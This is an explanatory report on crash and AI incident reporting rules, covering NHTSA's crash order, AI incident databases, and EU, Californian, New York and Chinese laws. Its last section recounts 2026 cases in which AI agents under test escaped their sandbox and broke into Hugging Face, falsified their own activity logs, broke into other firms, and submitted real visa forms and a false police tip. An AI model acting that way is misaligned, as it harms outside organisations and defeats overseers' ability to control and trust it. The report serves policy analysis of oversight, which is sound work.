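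Cruise also filed the one-day and ten-day reports that the order then required. It correctly stated that a human driver had started the crash and that the robotaxi had braked, but in neither report did it mention that the robotaxi had then driven on, dragging a person trapped beneath it. The dragging was the most alarming fact, because other cars with the same software could do the same.

The DMV heard about the second movement from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise soon halted driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

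| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with closer supervision |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that General Motors had spent billions on. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

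Regulators can enforce a reporting deadline by comparing the dates of the crash and the report, but they need a second source to notice an omission. The police can describe the crash scene, but when the car is driverless, the company has the fullest record of what the software did. NHTSA says it checks reports against police records, news stories and complaints, and argues that independent verification would delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh. That is a good argument against verifying the first report, but a weaker one against requiring the complete recording a few days later, at least when somebody has been badly hurt.

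### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. In an agency presentation, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. Cars and other light vehicles accounted for 1,437 of them, including 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system on. In 97% of rear-end collisions, the other vehicle ran into the automated one.

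In Los Angeles County, Waymo reported 69 crashes in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it also put more robotaxis on the road. The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Crash rates therefore can't be calculated from the published data, and the rise in crashes doesn't show that the vehicles became more dangerous.

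An invented example shows why this matters.

| | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 300 | 60 million | 5 |
| Company B | 40 | 4 million | 10 |

A has more than seven times as many crashes as B, but B's vehicles crash twice as often per mile. Even these rates would be misleading if A drove mostly in a crowded city centre and B on quiet suburban roads.

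Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. Robotaxi operators usually have detailed data almost immediately. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some send little or no data to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then learn of a crash weeks later from a complaint, or never. Suppose B's cars have no remote logging and B hears of only 10 of its 40 crashes. Its reported rate falls to 2.5 per million miles, which makes B look twice as safe as A.

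The order does little to correct this. It requires a company to report important new information it receives, but not to look for more. A carmaker that collects less data therefore has less to report, like the chemical firm that never tests its solvent.

When NHTSA first released the data in 2022, its administrator, Steven Cliff, warned that they "may raise more questions than they answer". According to WHDH's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts*, two of the technologies with the most reported crashes, Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's robotaxis, were also among the most widely used.

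Readers of the public data often can't tell what happened in a crash, either. Companies send NHTSA the full written narrative, but they may ask it to keep that narrative confidential, along with the version of the system and whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for. Tesla withheld the narratives of four crashes in September 2026 that involved its new Cybercab with a test driver on board. One put someone in hospital. The public data therefore don't show who was at fault, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026).

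The agency replies that the order is an early-warning system for defects, was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can demand mileage when it investigates. That is a fair answer for finding defects, since one honest report of a car dragging a woman along a street would have justified an inquiry however many miles Cruise had driven. But legislators and passengers also want to know whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, which requires crash rates per mile. They would also need a rate to judge the safety of AI models.

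### Crash rates where mileage is known

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Its researchers used the figures in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study that the company funded. They sorted the crashes from 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types and compared the rates with human benchmarks based on police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with reported injuries, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives an 85% reduction for suspected serious injuries.

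Waymo has an interest in such results, so the study by Teoh and colleagues is a useful check. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, and released the study in July 2026, before peer review. They started with 1,692 records that companies had filed under the order from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then narrowed these to 736 by excluding incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation off, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car.

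Many of these were still too minor to compare with police records of human crashes. Teoh and colleagues asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. At least two of the three authors had to agree on the answer. About 22% of the crashes passed this test: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). These counts can't be used to rank the companies either, because only Waymo had published its driverless mileage.

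Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened during about 50 million miles with no human driver, a rate of roughly 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years covered about 222 billion miles, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than theirs, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles. By city, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

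The result depends on guesses about which crashes people would have reported, and on mileage data from Waymo. It also covers a period when the driverless cars did not use motorways. Still, a 68% gap is large enough to allow for a fair amount of error, so the study is good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers in those conditions. It is not evidence about other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every narrative by hand will become impossible as fleets grow, and they want better national data on crashes and mileage.

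### From four reports to an investigation

The reports have been more useful for the purpose NHTSA intended. In October 2024 the agency identified four reports of a Tesla crashing after it entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. All four cars were using Full Self-Driving, which despite its name was a Level 2 system that needed an attentive driver. One of them hit and killed a pedestrian.

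NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas to find out whether the system could detect when its cameras no longer had a clear view and respond properly. The crashes had happened in different parts of the country, and police officers at one would have had little reason to connect it with the others. NHTSA could connect them because the reports came to one place and recorded that the system had been on.

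Opening an investigation lets NHTSA demand the mileage and technical data that the standing order leaves out, though it does not establish a defect. In 2026, a commenter proposed dropping driver-assistance systems from the order. NHTSA refused because reports on those systems had already informed many investigations.

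## Powerful AI models: from voluntary disclosure to reporting laws, from 2018

NHTSA could order Tesla and Waymo to report crashes because it already regulated cars. No agency had similar authority over general-purpose models, which one customer may use to draft contracts and another to write malicious software. For several years, outsiders compiled the main organised records of AI failures from news stories.

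### Databases built from the news

Several groups began to catalogue AI failures from 2018. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) names two catalogues that became prominent and are still active: the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Each contains hundreds of incidents, mostly from newspapers and the trade press. Anyone can submit an incident for the editors to review.

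In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) took aviation as the model for the AI Incident Database and argued that companies repeated mistakes because nobody kept a collective record of them. But a journalist writing about a chatbot lacks the first-hand knowledge of a pilot who reports to NASA, and may have only the victim's account and a company statement. Neither is likely to explain what went wrong inside the model.

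The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a third collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, which also searches the news. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the three collections have different criteria for what to include. The AI Incident Database accepts events in which someone alleges that an AI system did harm or nearly did. AIAAIC also accepts potential harm, but only if the event has become public. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights.

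Near misses, however defined, seldom make the news. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) criticized such databases for not tracking near misses, vulnerabilities or anticipated risks, and for covering catastrophic risks comparatively little. If a developer's own tests show that a model can help build a weapon, journalists won't hear of it unless the company publishes the result or somebody leaks it.

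Developers don't see every incident either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The evidence may also be scattered among the model's developer, the cloud company and the firm that built the app. Incidents are also hard to count, because if one flaw in a model harms the customers of fifty apps, a database could record one incident or fifty.

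### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 several leading developers voluntarily promised the White House that they would report their systems' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. They also promised to let outsiders look for and report vulnerabilities. Some developers separately promised the British government early or priority access to their models so that it could build better tests.

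These promises carried no penalties, and each company could decide for itself what counted as a limitation. Participation was less of a problem than it had been for nanomaterials, because few companies build the most advanced models and the leading ones took part. The weakness was in what they disclosed. California's legislators later stated in the opening of their own law that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

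Companies were also reluctant to share test results with each other. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), they feared leaks of intellectual property and didn't know whether sharing would break antitrust law.

### Who should learn what

Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers give different information to different recipients. The team, which included Google DeepMind staff, treated trade secrets as a serious concern.

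| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, data, computing power, uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, cases in which procedures failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

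If a customer used a model to write malware, for example, other developers would learn how he did it, but nothing about the model's architecture or training data. The boundary is less clear for a technique that makes a model follow instructions, which is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. Kolt and colleagues don't settle who should learn about such a technique.

Only developers that contributed information would receive any from the others. In the game that Coglianese and colleagues described, firms did best if they all kept quiet. Under this rule, a silent firm would miss its rivals' safety findings, so it would have an incentive to report, whose strength would depend on how useful those findings were. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. Reports could be anonymous to competitors but generally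 not to the government.

For a compulsory system, they propose a safe harbour from legal liability, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They also recognise Wagner's problem, that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They leave open whether reports should be due a fixed number of days before release or once a model reaches some level of capability, which is harder to define.

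*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers incidents across the whole economy, not just at a few developers. It recommends three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report specified incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could report what they saw. CSET argues that each channel misses something by itself. In healthcare, voluntary reporting left gaps and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, as safety boards do in transport.

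### Warning people who can still act

O'Brien and colleagues concentrate on hazards and borrow from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to people who can fix it before criminals learn of it. After interviewing 66 experts, they propose a similar process for dangerous AI capabilities. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside tester, reports the capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes serious reports to "defenders", who can reduce the danger.

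In one scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency, which checks the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find the flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

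The scenario is optimistic, but it shows what a government could do with a hazard report besides restrict the product. This approach works less well for dangers nobody knows how to patch. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that no existing agency is clearly responsible for reports about a model's ability to deceive people or act autonomously, so the coordinator might have to handle them itself.

They estimate that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to process between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of which would at first come from five to ten companies. The budget is small, but the plan faces legal obstacles. A tester who asks a model for nuclear secrets and gets them may have committed a crime. Confirming that a model can design an illegal drug might require someone to make the drug. Vague definitions could also produce too many reports from companies afraid of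 liability and too few from those unsure that a safe harbour covers them.

O'Brien and colleagues considered several organizations that could host the coordinator. One was the US AI Safety Institute, partly because companies might be less wary of a body that was not a regulator. The FAA had put NASA in charge of pilots' reports for much the same reason.

### The first federal duty, 2023 to 2025

Before these proposals appeared, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already required companies to tell the federal government about "dual-use foundation models". These were models that could, for instance, make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control.

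A company can't be sure before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the order used computing power as a substitute. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly genetic sequences. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

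Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes about 1.02 × 10^26, and the company has to report. The extra training may barely change how dangerous the model is, but the company can calculate in advance whether it has to report.

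The order required companies to describe their training activities, say who owned and possessed the weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Companies had to report this whether or not anyone had been hurt. The order did not cover incidents, and Kolt and colleagues note that it did not specify exactly what the reports should contain.

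Its legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Earlier governments had used that section only for limited surveys of the defence industry, so O'Brien and colleagues doubted that it could support complex, indefinite reporting. They also thought that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which received the reports, was poorly placed to share the information widely with other agencies.

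The courts never settled the question. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had adopted the rule. NHTSA's crash reporting, which had a clearer legal basis, has lasted longer.

### Europe's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

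A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These are harms that have happened, although *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) treats breaches of rights as a partial exception. Software that illegally rejects older applicants breaches their rights even if nobody can show what a particular applicant lost.

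Article 73 has had little practical effect so far. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The delay did not affect Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Developers can sign the Code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. Signatories promise a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. The Act's definition of a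 serious incident leaves out this important hazard.

The Code also requires signatories to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report must describe the risks they found and explain why they consider them acceptable. They must update it if they later have good reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. This is the Code's main duty to report hazards. Article 55 also requires developers to test their models, which makes it harder for them to avoid this duty by not looking for hazards.

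### California's four incidents

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have begun to. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

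1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

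A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Act does not specify whether a smaller harm counts under the second category if the risk behind it was catastrophic.

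Only the fourth category requires a report before anyone has been hurt. The exception for tests keeps the state from receiving reports of staged deceptions, but developers are also most likely to catch a model deceiving them during tests.

The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it is not a general duty to report hazards. Members of the public can also file confidential reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review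 the public's.

Other parts of SB 53 deal with hazards. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must keep the full version for five years.

Such developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, so a reporting duty that began at release would miss that period. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies.

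A company that never assessed the risk would have nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly closes that gap by requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing these risks, including those from internal use, though each developer writes its own plan.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, a protection O'Brien and colleagues had found missing in 2024. The protection covers only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who noticed something alarming would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 gives companies no safe harbour. The state can't release their reports under its public records law, but SB 53 doesn't keep the reports out of court, whereas Parliament did so for some railway returns in 1842.

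### New York narrows its trigger

New York's legislature passed a broader law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that the original definition of a "safety incident" included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. Examples were a model acting autonomously without a user's request, unauthorised access to its weights, and a critical failure of its controls. A first violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million.

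Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, only after she and the legislature had agreed on changes. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement in March 2026. It adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

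Hochul had a reasonable point about clarity, because the original list included "unauthorized use" of a model, and customers break AI companies' rules constantly. But the theft of model weights is about as definite an event as a derailment, and the change also removed it as a trigger unless someone dies or is injured.

In other respects New York is stricter than California. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. As in California, large developers must send summaries of risks from internal use, but the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

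### China's rules, and the countries without any

China's first reporting rules for generative AI dealt with content. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, require a company that discovers its service producing illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. In China, illegal content includes some political speech. Companies must also report people who use the service for illegal activities. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, which also gives the state some information about hazards.

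Since November 2025, separate Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. These rules would apply to an AI company that suffered a serious breach, though they are not specific to AI.

Whether China has an AI incident-reporting law therefore depends on what counts as one. Wei and Heim include China in their list, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that only the EU, California and New York had made AI-specific incident reporting mandatory as of May 2026. A company that reports a forbidden image complies with China's content rule but tells officials almost nothing about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

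Many other governments have no rule on reporting serious AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined four areas of AI policy and found that rules were most often missing for serious incidents. Of the 105 entries on such incidents, 78 recorded that no rule existed. Britain and Australia each had more than 40 provisions across the four areas, but only two on reporting incidents.

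### The duties compared

| Duty | Harm or hazard | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (delayed) | Harm | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority | No routine publication | Administrative fines |
| EU, Article 55 and Code: incidents | Harm; under the Code, also serious security breaches | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No routine publication | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
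| EU Code: model reports | Hazard | Signatories | Release of a model | By release, with updates | AI Office | Summary where needed | Fines under the Act |
| California: incident types 1 to 3 | Harm | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for urgent cases | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
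| California: incident type 4 | Hazard | Frontier developers | Deception by a model | As above | As above | As above | As above |
| California: release reports | Hazard | Large frontier developers | Release of a model | By release | The public | Public, with redactions | Up to $1 million |
| California: internal-use summaries | Hazard | Large frontier developers | Calendar | Every 3 months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | Up to $1 million |
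| New York: incidents (from 2027) | As in California | Frontier developers | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for urgent cases | Anonymous yearly summary from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| New York: internal-use summaries (from 2027) | Hazard | Large frontier developers | Calendar | Every 3 months, or an agreed schedule | Same office | Confidential | As above |
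| China: generative AI measures | Illegal content or use | Service providers | Discovery | Promptly | Authorities in charge | None required | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension |
| China: cybersecurity incidents | Mainly harm | Network operators | Incident above a set severity | Generally 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Internet regulator or the sector's authority | None required | Under cybersecurity law |

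Fines can be much larger in Europe than in California. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, while California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for these fines. Frontier developers below that threshold must still report incidents in California and New York, but neither law sets a penalty if they don't.

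### Stolen weights and a dangerous test result

Two hypothetical cases show what these triggers leave out. In the first, a developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model, but it knows of no one who has been hurt.

California does not require an incident report for the theft, and New York won't either, though New York's original text would have counted the theft itself as a safety incident. A signatory of the European Code has five days to report it. China's cybersecurity rules could require a report within hours if the breach is severe enough.

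If the thief later uses the model in an attack that kills someone, the theft becomes reportable in California, but the developer may never learn that the two are connected. *Designing escalation criteria* describes this as a general problem, since a developer can see the theft or misuse of its model but not what happens afterwards outside its systems. It recommends reporting before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. The theft of model weights clearly meets the last condition and may well meet the others.

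In the second case, testers find that an unreleased model gives expert help with making a biological weapon. This is not a reportable incident under any of the Western laws. If the company released the model, it would then describe the risk to the AI Office under the European Code and to the public in California. If it only used the model internally, California would receive a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, perhaps three months later. If it put the model aside, it might not have to tell anyone.

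American chemical firms have 30 days to report a result like that, even if they have never sold the chemical. None of these AI laws sets a similar deadline that starts when a test reveals a dangerous capability. The European Code comes closest, with its updates to the reports on released models. Because many test results are ambiguous, such a deadline might lead companies to report every doubtful one. The EPA kept its reporting duty despite having the same problem.

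New York could add reporting requirements without passing another law. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office that receives the reports may consider additional requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency.

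## The AI incidents of 2026 and what the reporting laws caught

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then, California's SB 53 had been in force for six months and Europe's requirement to report serious incidents for almost a year. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

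### Who found the breach and who investigated it

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on its models, one of them unreleased. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, gives these dates.

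For five days, the public knew about the attack but not its source. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have disclosed the attack if Hugging Face had not done so first. OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape by another unreleased model on 20 July, which suggests some willingness to volunteer bad news, but that was also after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside investigation at about the same time. OpenAI had given them access voluntarily and set the terms. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the groups could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had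 worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure.

The investigators could therefore explain a good deal about the agents but very little about the company. A regulator would want to find out what OpenAI knew in May and how it responded. Under the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, by contrast, the Board of Trade chose the engineers who investigated and had to publish their findings.

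California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. They have had similar trouble with Anthropic, whose Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the letter, Casar's office asks again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, a question Anthropic had not answered in August.

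### Was the breach reportable in California?

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of the four require harm that did not occur.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Limited financial harm, far below the law's $1 billion |
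| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Control arguably lost, but no death or injury |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Unclear |

An incident of the fourth kind must meet three conditions. One is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this condition, since they were cheating on a test that OpenAI had set, but also that the agents might simply have been using every available means to complete it. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger.

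The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading seems closer to the text. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

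The last condition, that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. A break-in that injured no one and did limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths. A model capable of such a break-in is arguably more dangerous than its predecessors, but as Arnold and Llerena point out, the same is true of most improvements in AI. If that were enough to meet the condition, almost any advance would count.

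They concluded that the answer was "arguably" no. State officials were more definite. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. No court has ruled on the question, but the office receives the reports, so another developer with a similar incident could reasonably take its view as permission not to report.

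New York and Illinois have copied California's definition, so the same doubt would arise under their laws.

Arnold and Llerena's strongest criticism is that the test is circular. A report is meant to prompt an investigation, but a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether its model was being deceptive or whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and so whether it has to report. The American order on car crashes avoids this problem because its triggers are facts that need no interpretation, such as a deployed airbag.

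Even a reportable incident would have told the state very little, because the law asks for not much more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know to judge the danger, including:

- how secure the test environment was;
- whether the instructions or incentives pushed the models towards this behaviour;
- how the models' safeguards differed from those of public versions;
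- how long the company took to detect the breach and to stop it;
- whether anything similar had happened before;
- what would have to change before the company resumed testing.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Wiener has a stake in that claim, and nobody can test it because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which might have answered some of these questions without waiting for an incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

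### Notification without an investigation in Europe

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But European law did not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry, so a developer could comply fully while its competitors repeated its mistake. American nuclear companies had the same problem before Three Mile Island, and set up an institute to circulate such lessons only after the accident.

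Information that reaches European regulators could also help American officials. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign governments that have signed a suitable agreement. Without such an agreement, European officials could know more than California's officials about an incident at a Californian company.

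In the United States, no federal law required a report either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), describes several duties that apply to companies in general. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data, and federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. These duties all depend on some other kind of damage, so a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if no data leaked and no investor or customer lost anything.

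### How long the affected organisations waited

In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, which were less serious than the Hugging Face breach but more useful for studying delay. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was filling in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them.

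In the other case, Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. Claude wrote that it might have information about a case and submitted the form. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, where a filter had marked it as spam.

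The third case concerns OpenAI and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* states that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. The article is an opinion column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, so this figure is less certain than the Philadelphia dates, which come from the police.

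| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False murder tip, Philadelphia (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| 19 visa forms, August (Anthropic) | About 3 to 9 weeks | About 1 to 2 weeks | 38 to 68 days |
| 1 visa form, May (Anthropic) | About 4 to 5 months | About 1 to 2 weeks | 130 to 160 days |
| Medicare portal, Australia (OpenAI) | – | – | 84 days |

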